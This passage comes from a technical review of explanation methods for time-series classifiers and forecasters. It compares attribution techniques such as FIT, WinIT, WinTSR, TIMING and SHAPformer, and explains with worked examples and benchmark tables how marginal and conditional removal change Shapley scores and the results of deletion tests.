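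The written description of step 2 hides a feature only at that time step, but the formula hides it throughout the window. Hiding it throughout the window gives the feature the same relevance at every lag, so the method cannot distinguish a forecaster that uses x at lag 1 and z at lag 7 from one that uses x at lag 7 and z at lag 1. An analyst should follow the written description.

With raw gradients from a TCN, rescaling raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 on the middle box and from 0.225 to 0.335 on the moving box. This measure is high when a method marks all the informative cells and few others. A perfect map scores 1, so the improved maps were still poor. They also took a lot of computation, as a table of this size can require up to 2,550 extra attribution maps.

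In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues still cited the benchmark as evidence that saliency methods do not reliably find importance over time. But Ismail and colleagues tested only classifiers that output one label after the last time step, so the result may not carry over to forecasters. Few papers on later methods addressed this question.

### Predictions that change as data arrive

Some models update a prediction with every new reading, as a hospital alarm does. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, ask which of the latest readings accounts for a change in such a prediction. Their method, FIT, scores a set of features S at time t as

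$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1})\bigr) - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t})\bigr)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The first term is the total shift in the prediction between t − 1 and t, and the second is the shift that remains unexplained when the model gets only the new readings of S. A second network, trained on the same data, fills in the other new readings with plausible values.

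In an invented example, new readings raise a patient's predicted risk of death from 10% to 40%, a shift of 0.311. With only the new heart rate, the model would have predicted 35%, leaving a gap of 0.005, so heart rate scores the difference, 0.306. With only the new blood pressure, it would have predicted 12%, so blood pressure scores 0.059. A negative score means that seeing those readings alone moves the prediction further from its final value.

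FIT assigns importance to a reading only through the prediction made at the same moment. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, extended the idea to delayed effects with a method called WinIT. Let i(a, b) be the change in the prediction at time b when a feature's values from time a to time b are unknown. The importance of the single reading at time a for the prediction at b is

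$$I(a,b) = i(a,b) - i(a+1,b)$$

WinIT scores a reading by how much hiding it changes later predictions. Suppose the risk predicted at noon changes by 0.30 if heart rate is unknown from 9 a.m. onwards, and by 0.05 if it is unknown from 10 a.m. The 9 a.m. reading then scores 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 for that prediction. WinIT averages such scores over the predictions in a window after the reading. It hides the later readings as well so that the model can't infer the hidden one from them.

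The next table covers artificial tests with known answers. In the spike test, the label changes from 0 to 1 as soon as one feature spikes, and in the delayed version it changes some steps later. In the state test, a hidden state determines which feature sets the label, and the important cells are those where the state switches. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve. DeepLIFT, a relative of Integrated Gradients, takes one large step from the baseline to the input instead of following a path.

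| Method | Spike | Delayed spike | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 | 0.022 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.022 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.278 |
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.260 |

FIT's score dropped sharply with the delay, as its formula would suggest. The state test, in which the relevant feature changes over time, was hard for every method. Leung and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods on real data depended heavily on how the test removed important readings.

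### Learned masks

*Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021) introduces Dynamask, which gives each input cell a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts these numbers by gradient descent. A cell keeps its value if its number is near 1, and is replaced by a value built from the same feature at neighbouring times if its number is near 0. The optimisation favours a small set of cells that keeps the prediction close to the original and penalises masks that jump between time steps, so the finished map is sparse and easy to read.

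If a temperature has been steadily high all week, replacing a reading with neighbouring values changes nothing. The mask can then show only changes in temperature as important, even if the model relies on its level. On artificial series whose class depends on rising and falling stretches, *TimeX++* (2024) shows Integrated Gradients marking large areas as important and Dynamask finding only one or two of several relevant segments. This evidence consists of plots of individual samples, chosen to illustrate a competing method.

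*Series Saliency* (2020) applied a learned mask to forecasters and tested it on a linear model that uses only the last 50 values of a 300-step input window. The map highlighted particular features within the first 50 lags and was uniform at older lags, which matches the model. Few studies of forecasting explanations include a test like this, though it takes little effort and the correct answer is known.

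### Hiding cells in forecasters

The simplest perturbation method, ablation, replaces one input cell at a time and records how much the forecast changes. For the river model's 3,285 weather cells, this takes 3,286 runs, including one on the original input, and each run returns all eight forecast steps. PAX-TS also perturbs the input locally and measures the change in the forecast. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, it came close to one of the two planted lags.

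Changing one cell at a time can give misleading importance scores when cells interact. In the product x(lag 1) × x(lag 2) × z with all values at 1, setting any one cell to 0 cuts the forecast from 1 to 0, so each cell scores 1 and the scores add up to three times the forecast. If the forecast is the larger of x(lag 1) and x(lag 2), and both are 1, setting either one to 0 changes nothing, so both score 0. Shapley values give each cell 1/3 in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

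*WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025) combines ablation with the two-step idea of Ismail and colleagues. It first hides all features at one lag and records the change in the forecast, then hides each cell (one feature at one lag) separately and multiplies the two changes. Because it measures changes in the forecast itself, it does not have to recompute an attribution map after each masking. With five features and 96 lags, it needs 96 + 480 = 576 perturbed runs per forecast.

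They compared it with ten other methods on hourly electricity use and road traffic, where five forecasting models predicted the next 24 hours from the last 96. In one test they hid the 5–15% of cells with the highest scores, which should change the forecast a lot. In the other they kept only those cells, which should change it little. The table gives the average rank (1 is best) of six of the eleven methods over both tests and all five models.

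| Method | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| WinTSR | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Ablation | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Rescaling (Ismail and colleagues) | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| WinIT | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| Dynamask | 10.2 | 10.6 |

Plain ablation outperformed every earlier method designed for time series, and Dynamask came last on both datasets. WinTSR and ablation may have done well partly because they score cells by replacing them with random values, and the tests also hide cells. Integrated Gradients was better at finding the cells with the largest effects. Hiding its top cells from iTransformer, the most accurate forecaster tested, changed the electricity forecasts by 16.1, compared with 12.7 for WinTSR's top cells. It ranked lower because keeping only its top cells preserved the forecasts poorly.

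Multiplying by the time score can also distort the importance of individual cells. In the forecaster 8x(lag 1) + 2z(lag 1) + 2w(lag 7), with all inputs at 1 and replacements at 0, hiding either z or w moves the forecast by 2. Hiding everything at lag 1 moves it by 10, and hiding everything at lag 7 moves it by 2, so z scores 20 and w scores 4. (WinTSR normalises the time scores, which changes these numbers but still ranks z above w.) A high WinTSR score can therefore mean that a cell shares its time step with an important one. If two features at the same lag cancel each other out, both score 0 because their time score is 0.

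### Opposite effects and the benchmarks of 2025

Many tests of attribution maps hide all the top-ranked cells at once, which favours methods whose top cells push the output in the same direction. Suppose four cells contribute +4, −4, +1 and +1 to an output. Hiding the first two leaves the output unchanged, while hiding the last two changes it by 2. The test would therefore score a method that ranks the last two highest above one that correctly ranks the first two highest.

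Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) showed in *TIMING* how much this can distort comparisons. Their alternative measure hides the top cells one after another and adds up the absolute size of each change, giving 8 for the correct ranking above and 2 for the wrong one. They applied both measures to a recurrent network that predicts deaths in intensive care. Extrmask and ContraLSP are newer learned-mask methods.

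| Method | Predictions unchanged after hiding 20% of cells at once (lower is better) | Summed change, hiding 50 cells in turn (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 92.1% | 0.013 |
| Extrmask | 93.2% | 0.204 |
| Integrated Gradients | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |

The learned-mask methods looked best under the old measure largely because they tended to give no importance to cells that pushed against the prediction. The new measure keeps opposite effects from cancelling, and under it the ranking reversed, with Integrated Gradients, by then eight years old, outperforming the learned-mask methods. The new measure can also mislead. Jang and colleagues note that a method could inflate its score by alternating between positive and negative cells when it orders the removals.

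TIMING improves on Integrated Gradients, which scales the entire window up from the baseline together. The model is therefore never tested on a storm without the dry spell before it, or the reverse, and the partly scaled inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. TIMING keeps random segments of the series at their actual values while it scales the rest, then averages the gradients over many choices of segments. It loses completeness as a result, so its scores need not add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the actual series and for the baseline.

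When zeros replaced the hidden cells, TIMING's advantage over the next best method ranged from 1% on a freezer-monitoring dataset to 110% on boiler data. When averages replaced them, it tied with GradientSHAP on the intensive-care data. In one artificial test, where the important cells were planted in advance, TIMING recovered fewer of them than ContraLSP, scoring 0.434 against 0.851 on a recall measure. Jang and colleagues argue that planted cells are a poor standard because the model may not use them.

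Explanations must also be stable. A forecaster that runs daily receives almost the same history each time, so the explanation of a past event should not change much from one day to the next without a reason. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) found that saliency maps can assign different importance to the same time steps in overlapping windows, and can change when only the order of the features changes. This work was exploratory and again used classifiers.

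The next table shows what each method was first tested on.

| Method | What a score measures | First tests |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal saliency rescaling | Change in the attribution map | Classifiers only |
| FIT | Share of a shift in the prediction that a reading explains | Classifiers only |
| WinIT | Effect of a reading on later predictions | Classifiers only |
| TIMING | Gradient with random segments kept at real values | Classifiers only |
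| Dynamask | Place in a learned mask | Classifiers and regression models |
| Series Saliency | Place in a learned mask | Forecasters |
| PAX-TS | Change in the forecast after a local perturbation | Forecasters |
| WinTSR | Change in the forecast for the cell times change for its lag | Both |

Islam and Fox later tested rescaling and WinIT on forecasters, with the mixed results above, but their comparison left out TIMING. Work on forecasters is growing. *NVExplain* (2026), for instance, explains 72-step forecasts from MOMENT, a general-purpose pretrained model, and uses attention weights, Integrated Gradients and TimeSHAP as baselines.

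### Explanations built into the model

Some forecasting models compute importance scores as part of making the forecast. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, which Lim and colleagues published in 2021, does so in two places. At each time step, a small variable selection network assigns the input variables weights that add up to 1. Later, for each forecast step, an attention layer assigns the past time steps weights that also add up to 1. Transformers usually have several attention heads that each transform the data differently, so their weights are hard to combine. The heads in this model share one transformation, so averaging their weights gives a single weight per past step.

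An attention weight alone does not determine how much a time step contributes, because the layer multiplies the weight by a value computed from the data. If lag 1 has a weight of 0.7 and a value of 0.1, and lag 7 has a weight of 0.3 and a value of 5, lag 1 contributes 0.07 and lag 7 contributes 1.5, more than twenty times as much. In the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a recurrent layer also processes the series before the attention layer, so the state at lag 7 already contains information from older steps. A high weight on lag 7 may therefore reflect an event at lag 20.

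Researchers in language processing have argued since 2019 about whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based scores, and that very different weights could produce almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that altering the weights for one example does not show that a model could have learned the altered weights, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Both papers concern text, but there is evidence from time series for each side.

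Evidence on whether attention locates importance is mixed. Tonekaboni and colleagues included RETAIN, an attention-based medical model, in their spike test. Hiding the readings it rated highest lowered its performance (AUC) by only 0.001, compared with 0.375 for the same test using Integrated Gradients on a standard network. RETAIN explains only its own predictions, so the result may reflect what the model had learned as much as how well its weights locate importance. *What about the Latent Space?* compared several classifiers and explanation methods, and found that an LSTM with attention over the input cells gave consistently reliable maps. This form of attention may have done better because it acts directly on the inputs, before a recurrent layer mixes them.

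Additive models avoid the problem by making the prediction a plain sum of contributions. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, describe one called GATSM, whose prediction at time t is

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_{u=1}^{t}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_{u,m}\bigl(x_{u,m},\,X_{1:t}\bigr)$$

where u runs over the time steps so far and m over the features. Each term is an attention weight for step u times a learned function of one feature's value. A user can read off the weight of each step, the effect of each feature value regardless of time, and the product of the two, which is the cell's exact contribution. An earlier additive model, NATM, used a separate function for every cell with no link to the others, so it could not represent patterns across time steps and needed series of a fixed length.

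GATSM had the best average rank of 16 models on eight datasets, 3.4 against 4.1 for a standard transformer. It clearly beat the transformer on two datasets with few samples, explaining 49% of the variance in energy use where the transformer explained 26%. It did worse than the transformer on four datasets with important patterns over time, such as air quality, where it explained 58% of the variance and the transformer explained 71%. Each task had a single output, so the results show how much accuracy transparent models lose in classification and regression more than in long-horizon forecasting.

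The sum is exact, but a cell's own contribution doesn't include its whole effect on the prediction. GATSM computes its attention weights from all the features, so a jump in blood pressure can change how much weight the model gives to every other reading at that hour. In the sum, this effect appears in the contributions of the other readings. An analyst who wants to know what the model would predict without the jump has to rerun it, as with any other network.

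### Signals without a location

All of these methods score individual time points, but some signals are not localized in time. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) considers a model that identifies the frequency of a single wave. Only the spacing between the highlighted peaks in the attribution map matters, and when several waves overlap, a reader cannot work out the model's strategy from the map.

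With hourly data, a model can forecast a noiseless sinusoidal daily cycle by copying the value from 24 hours before the forecast hour, reversing the sign of the deviation from the mean 12 hours before, or combining the last two values in the right proportions. All three methods give identical forecasts. Their attribution maps highlight lag 24, lag 12, and lags 1 and 2, respectively, and none shows that the model relies on a daily cycle.

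*What about the Latent Space?* tested attribution methods on artificial series built from sine waves. The class depended on a short distinctive shape at some position in four experiments, and on the frequency, phase or amplitude of a wave in the other six. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP produced readable maps for the shapes but not for the wave properties. The classifiers had mostly learned the task, and a convolutional network classified 96% of cases correctly when the class depended on frequency or phase. An LSTM got 52% on phase, which is close to guessing, so its maps for that task can't be used to judge the explanation methods. An earlier version of the study, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance*, reached the same conclusion for a dominant frequency or trend, and suggested that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT could work if redesigned.

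An analyst can attribute a model's output to frequencies instead of time steps, because a Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of waves without losing information. *Time series saliency maps* extends Integrated Gradients to any such reversible transformation and proves that completeness still holds, meaning that the frequency scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. *FreqLens* (2026) builds frequency attribution into a forecaster.

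Frequency scores have the opposite weakness, since a brief event spreads over many frequencies, each with a small amplitude. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) found that explanations in time and in frequency can highlight different features of the same input. When a series contained both a wave and a short shape, the wave contributed so much more to the model's output that it also dominated the explanation in time. Computing both explanations would be useful for a model of electricity demand, which follows strong cycles but also responds to sudden cold snaps.

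### Concepts with a time window

A forecast can also depend on how readings relate to each other. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that a single score per cell cannot express how a value at one time changed the influence of a variable at another time, and that methods adapted to time series have the same flaw. For example, x(lag 1), x(lag 2) and z would each score 1/3 whether a model multiplied them or averaged them.

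Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, replace the cell with a larger unit. They take a trained hospital model and leave it unchanged. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild the model's internal signals from a small number of recurring patterns, then produces a dictionary of 1,280 concepts that apply to all patients. Each concept has a short list of variables. For each patient, the method places up to four time windows per concept, each a bell curve with a centre μ and a width σ:

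$$g(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

An explanation might then read "lactate and blood pressure, around hour 6" instead of listing dozens of separate scores. A second network, trained afterwards, selects the concepts behind each prediction. It learns to choose windows that reproduce the model's prediction on their own and change it when removed.

Yeo and colleagues tested the method on two large collections of intensive-care records, with 135 and 132 variables over 48 hours. The models were again classifiers, predicting death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and stays of more than a week. For four of the five models, removing the events that the new method rated highest changed the predictions more than removing those rated highest by Integrated Gradients, TimeSHAP, Dynamask, FIT or WinIT. The new method had some advantage in this comparison because its selector,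 unlike the other methods, is trained on a goal very close to what the test measures.

Four clinicians rated the concepts' plausibility between 4.07 and 4.40 on average, apparently on a five-point scale. A language model wrote the concept labels from typical patient records, so the ratings show that the concepts make medical sense, but not that the hospital model uses them as the labels suggest. The training also penalises concepts that mix variables from different organ systems. This makes the concepts easier to name, but a pattern that links the heart and the kidneys is more likely to be split between two concepts.

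## When neighbouring time steps carry the same information

Most series change little between readings, so neighbouring values carry much of the same information. If it was warm an hour ago, it is probably warm now. We can simulate such a series by multiplying each value by 0.9 and adding random noise to get the next one. Neighbouring values then have a correlation of 0.9. The correlation is still 0.48 between values seven steps apart, and it takes 22 steps to drop below 0.1.

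A forecaster trained on such a series can get nearly the same information from several lags. To find out which of them mattered, an attribution method removes some values and puts others in their place, and the result depends on the replacement. Marginal removal replaces missing values without regard to the ones that remain. Conditional removal replaces them with values that are plausible given the ones that remain. If the values in a set S are present, the two payoffs are

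$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here x_S denotes the observed values and X_S̄ the missing ones. The missing values follow their marginal distribution in the first average and their conditional distribution given x_S in the second. Replacing missing values with their training average approximates marginal removal, and for linear models it gives exactly the same payoff.

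### One forecaster, three answers

Take an invented model that repeats the latest value:

forecast = x(lag 1)

The values at lags 1 and 2 are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Both are currently 1, so the forecast is 1. The average forecast is 0, which leaves one unit of credit to divide.

| Values present | Payoff, marginal removal | Payoff, conditional removal |
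|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Lag 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lag 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The payoffs differ only when lag 2 is present and lag 1 is missing. In that case, marginal removal sets lag 1 to its mean, 0, while conditional removal sets it to 0.9, its expected value when lag 2 is 1.

With marginal removal, lag 1 adds 1 in either joining order and lag 2 adds nothing. With conditional removal, lag 1 adds 1 if it joins first but only 0.1 if it joins after lag 2, for an average of 0.55. Lag 2 adds 0.9 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, for an average of 0.45. Asymmetric Shapley values are a variant that allows only some joining orders. If the earlier value has to join first, lag 2 gets 0.9 and lag 1 gets 0.1.

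| Method | Lag 1 | Lag 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional removal | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Conditional removal, earlier value joins first | 0.1 | 0.9 |

All three calculations are exact, and each divides the full unit of credit, so more data or more model runs would not make them agree.

Conditional removal spreads credit more widely as the window gets longer. Suppose the window has 24 steps from the same series and every value is 1. Marginal removal still gives lag 1 all the credit. Conditional removal gives 0.26 to lag 1, 0.16 to lag 2 and 0.11 to lag 3, and the other 21 lags share almost half. A smooth lag profile can therefore come from a model that uses only one value. The exchange-rate LSTM of Zhao and colleagues may be a milder case, since the centre of its profile moved about three steps into the past when they switched to conditional removal.

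### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal removal. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output, however the quantities are related in the outside world. Setting one input by hand leaves the others at their usual values, and the marginal formula computes the result. In their example, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model returns x₁. If both are 1, conditional removal gives each of them 0.25, although the model never uses x₂.

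Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional removal and used marginal removal as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal removal is the right definition, and that estimating the conditional version more accurately makes SHAP worse.

The main objection to marginal removal is that it creates inputs that could not occur. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, cite a census record that combines "never married" with "husband". For time series, *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* lists a Monday midnight followed by a Friday noon, a temperature of 30 °C in winter and sudden jumps in electricity demand. The model has never seen such inputs in training, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary.

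Two forecasters can even agree on every input that occurs and still get different scores. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* constructs a series in which the value at lag 1 is always δ times the value at lag 2, and compares

- Forecaster 1: βx(lag 1)
- Forecaster 2: βx(lag 1) + γ(x(lag 1) − δx(lag 2))

The bracket is always zero for this series, so the forecasts are identical. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients nevertheless both gave lag 2 an importance of 0 in the first forecaster and 0.20 in the second. The paper counts this difference as an error because attributions should depend only on how a model behaves on realistic data. Janzing and colleagues could reasonably call it correct, because a faulty reading at lag 2 would change the second forecast but not the first.

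The paper also requires a lag to score zero if it adds nothing once the other lags are known. Conditional Shapley values violate this, since they would give lag 2 half the credit in both forecasters. The requirement is a problem when the lags determine each other exactly, because either lag is then enough to work out the forecast and both would have to score zero.

In *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016), Owen and Prieur, by contrast, consider equal credit reasonable in such cases. Their extreme example is the function 10⁶x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is always 10⁶ times x₂. The first term is vastly larger, but the two inputs receive equal credit because either one alone determines the output.

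Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and support this with one experiment for each side. The first uses a model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs a ranking that is true to the model, because changing a feature that the model ignores does not affect the prediction.

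In the second experiment they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional removal spread credit back over the group and found more of the 40 genes. A researcher choosing genes for further tests cares about the biology, not which gene the model happened to pick, so the explanation should be true to the data. Marginal removal gave the same improvement when combined with a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours.

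Both questions come up in forecasting. An operator who suspects that the reading at lag 2 is wrong wants to know whether the error affects the forecast. In the repeating model it does not, so the marginal score of 0 is right. An operator whose data arrive a day late wants to know how much of the forecast can be recovered from the older reading. The answer is 0.9, the conditional payoff for lag 2 alone. The conditional score of 0.45 averages over joining orders and does not exactly match either situation.

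*DynSHAP* (2026), which explains survival models for patient records, draws the same distinction. Marginal removal estimates what the model would predict if someone changed a feature, while conditional removal estimates what it would predict for a realistic patient with that value.

### Letting the earlier value join first

Asymmetric Shapley values come from Frye, Rowat and Feige, who argue that the symmetry axiom is too strict when one input influences another. If yesterday's weather shapes today's and the reverse is impossible, an analyst might want to credit the source. They therefore replace the equal weighting of joining orders with a weight w(π) for each order π:

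$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{players up to and including } i) - v(\text{players before } i)\bigr]$$

The weights add up to 1, and equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. The other three axioms still hold. For a single time series, the natural choice is to put all the weight on the order from oldest to newest. Each time step's score is then what it adds to the information from all earlier steps.

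Frye and colleagues tried this on a recurrent network that detects epileptic seizures from one second of brain activity, recorded in 178 steps. The asymmetric scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary SHAP values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole second. The first 25 steps were therefore enough for nearly all of the network's accuracy. To check this, they trained separate classifiers on recordings cut to different lengths, and the classifiers' accuracy closely followed the running total of the asymmetric scores. The comparison with ordinary SHAP values is harder to interpret, because those used marginal removal and the asymmetric scores used conditional removal.

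The first value added gets the credit for all the information it shares with later ones, so a high score at the start of the window does not mean that the start is special. The recordings are arbitrary snapshots of continuous activity, and another 25 steps would probably have done as well. In the repeating forecaster, lag 2 scored 0.9 because it was the oldest value in a window of two. In the 24-step window with every value at 1, lag 2 scores 0.09, lag 1 still scores 0.1, and the oldest value, at lag 24, scores 0.089. Asymmetric scores for old lags therefore depend on where the analyst cuts off the history.

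Under marginal removal, the joining order makes no difference to the repeating forecaster, because lag 1 adds 1 either way. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) states this as a general property of marginal Shapley values, but the property holds only for models without interactions. If the forecast were x(lag 1) × x(lag 2), the value that joined last would still get all the credit.

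*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also uses causal knowledge, but changes the payoff instead of the order. It replaces conditioning on a value with intervening on it, so an included value affects only the quantities it causes. If the reading at lag 2 influences the one at lag 1, setting the lag 2 reading to 1 raises the expected value at lag 1 to 0.9, and the repeating forecaster's scores are again 0.55 and 0.45. If a hidden weather system drives both readings, setting one has no effect on the other, and the scores are 1 and 0, as with marginal removal. The scores therefore depend on the assumed causal structure, even with the same model and data.

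The *shapr* package computes conditional, asymmetric and causal Shapley values. The user supplies the causal order, which may be partial, and for causal values must also state which groups of features have a hidden common cause. Putting 24 lags in strict time order reduces the number of payoffs to estimate from 16.8 million to 25. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) proves that exact asymmetric values can be computed in polynomial time in some settings where computing ordinary SHAP values is #P-hard, meaning that an efficient exact method for the ordinary values is unlikely to exist.

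### Two copies of one signal

Redundancy also affects scores in trained networks, as Zhao and colleagues showed with TempShap, their cell-level method. They built artificial data with eight features. Two were equally noisy copies of a hidden signal that determined the outcome, and the other six were noise. The pair's joint value is the increase in squared error when both copies are missing. The table shows how much of this value was assigned to the pair by TempShap and by leave-one-out, a simpler method that removes one cell at a time from the complete input.

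| Correlation between the copies | Leave-one-out | Cell-level Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50% | 104% |
| 0.80 | 42% | 109% |
| 0.20 | 84% | 72% |

In the bottom row, the copies had little in common, and the results varied so much between runs that the methods cannot be distinguished. At a correlation of 0.98, leave-one-out missed half of the joint value. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to use one copy when the other is missing.

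A small calculation gives the same figure. Suppose the signal is 2, both copies are perfect, the model forecasts their average, and a missing copy is replaced with 0. Removing one copy lowers the forecast to 1, a squared error of 1. Removing both lowers it to 0, a squared error of 4. The two leave-one-out scores add up to 2, half the joint value of 4. In the Shapley calculation, adding the first copy cuts the error from 4 to 1 and adding the second cuts it from 1 to 0, so their Shapley values add up to the full 4. The copies in the test were two features, not two neighbouring lags, but the arithmetic is the same.

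Zhao and colleagues then repeated the test with whole features as players. With only 256 coalitions of eight features, they could compute the values exactly. The pair received 347% of its joint value, with a standard deviation of 124 percentage points across runs, and the split between the two copies was uneven and unstable. They point to two differences from the cell-level game. The coalitions are not the same, and removing a feature's entire history while its near-copy stays in place produces an input far from anything in the training data.

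The efficiency axiom allows this result because it fixes only the sum of all players' scores. If the pair got more than three times its joint value, the six noise features probably had large negative scores. Ranking features by absolute SHAP value would then have made the noise features look important.

### What deletion tests can establish

A deletion test also has to replace the inputs it removes, so it faces the same choice between marginal and conditional removal. Zhao and colleagues ran their test both ways on nine combinations of dataset and model, with three training runs each. They deleted cells in steps of 10% and gave more weight to early losses of accuracy, so a higher score means that deleting cells in the ranked order reduced accuracy sooner. The marginal version replaced deleted cells with their averages, as in the calculation of the attribution scores. The conditional version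 replaced them with their expected values given the remaining cells, estimated from a normal distribution fitted to the training data. Everything else, including the rankings, was the same.

| Ranking | Median score, average replacement | Median score, conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| TempShap, with signs | 0.931 | 0.097 |
| TempShap, absolute values | 0.901 | 0.269 |
| PAX-TS | 0.902 | 0.212 |
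| Leave-one-out | 0.892 | 0.216 |

The signed ranking beat PAX-TS, which perturbs one cell at a time, in 24 of 27 runs with average replacement but in only 3 with conditional replacement. The ranking by absolute values was unremarkable with average replacement but had the highest median with conditional replacement.

The signed ranking does well in the first test because it deletes the helpful cells first and leaves the harmful ones in place. Once the other cells are set to their averages, the harmful ones distort some forecasts so badly that they become worse than with no input at all. Conditional replacement fills the deleted cells with estimates based on their neighbours, which probably removes much of this error. Zhao and colleagues list the cause as an open problem.

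Bad estimates of the missing values do not explain the reversal. On the electricity-transformer data, the filled-in values were less accurate than a plain average in 22 of 72 checks. But even without that dataset, the signed ranking beat leave-one-out in only 5 of 18 runs.

The choice of replacement matters even for the repeating forecaster, where the correct ranking is obvious. With average replacement, deleting lag 1 changes the forecast by 1, and deleting lag 2 changes it by 0. With conditional replacement, the changes are 0.1 and 0. The gap between the two lags shrinks by 90%, so a little noise could hide the correct ranking.

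A deletion test therefore shows which ranking best identifies the cells whose removal does the most damage, for one model and one way of filling gaps. That is useful if gaps will be filled the same way in practice, for example by a control system that substitutes the average when a sensor fails. The test can't establish which kind of removal is right, and it favours methods that compute their scores with the same replacement. The loan experiment of Chen and colleagues has this bias too, because it set features to their average, so marginal scores were bound to do well. That was fair in their case because the question was how the applicant could change the model's output.

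A deletion test also does not measure how much information would be lost if a lag were unavailable, because that requires retraining the model without it. In the example, a model retrained without lag 1 would learn to use lag 2, and could reproduce 81% of the variance of the original forecasts. A claim that one explanation method beats another is more convincing if it holds under both kinds of replacement.

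### Forecasters that accept missing inputs

Some forecasting models can run on incomplete input, so there is no need to invent the missing values. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* introduces SHAPformer, a transformer built to do this. Its inputs are the previous week's electricity demand and covariates such as the temperature and the day of the week.

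SHAPformer hides an input by setting its attention score to minus infinity, which makes its attention weight zero. An ordinary transformer could behave unpredictably with parts of its input missing, so SHAPformer is trained with each past day and each covariate having a 50% chance of being hidden in every example. The Shapley players are the seven past days of demand and the six covariates, which makes 2¹³ = 8,192 coalitions, few enough to run the model on every one.

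| Electricity demand data | SHAPformer | Standard transformer with PermutationSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Typical forecast error | 266 MW | 263 MW |
| Training time | 3.5 hours | 0.3 hours |
| Time per explanation | 0.6 seconds | 484 seconds |

PermutationSHAP adds inputs in random orders and draws missing values from background data. With the paper's settings, it needs about 4.4 million model runs for one explanation. SHAPformer's speed advantage comes partly from grouping the inputs. A version of WindowSHAP with the same groups took 3.5 seconds on the standard transformer.

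The paper argues that SHAPformer's explanations are true to both the model and the data. If a network were trained this way on the series from the repeating forecaster, it would learn to output 0.9 × x(lag 2) when lag 1 is hidden, because that forecast has the lowest expected squared error. Its SHAP values would be 0.55 for lag 1 and 0.45 for lag 2, which is the conditional answer. These values would be true to the model in the sense that they are computed from outputs it does produce on partial inputs. But they would not show that changing lag 2 has no effect when lag 1 is present, so they would mislead someone worried about a faulty reading.

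In a test on artificial demand data, SHAPformer's feature importance was off by 1.6 percentage points on average, compared with 5.4 for the WindowSHAP variant and 8.0 for PermutationSHAP. The correct values came from applying SHAP to the process that generated the data, with rules to prevent impossible combinations of inputs. They therefore resembled conditional SHAP values, which favoured SHAPformer over the two methods that draw replacements at random. On real demand data, SHAPformer's importance scores varied by 1.6 percentage points between training runs, compared with 0.4 to 0.75 for the other SHAP methods.

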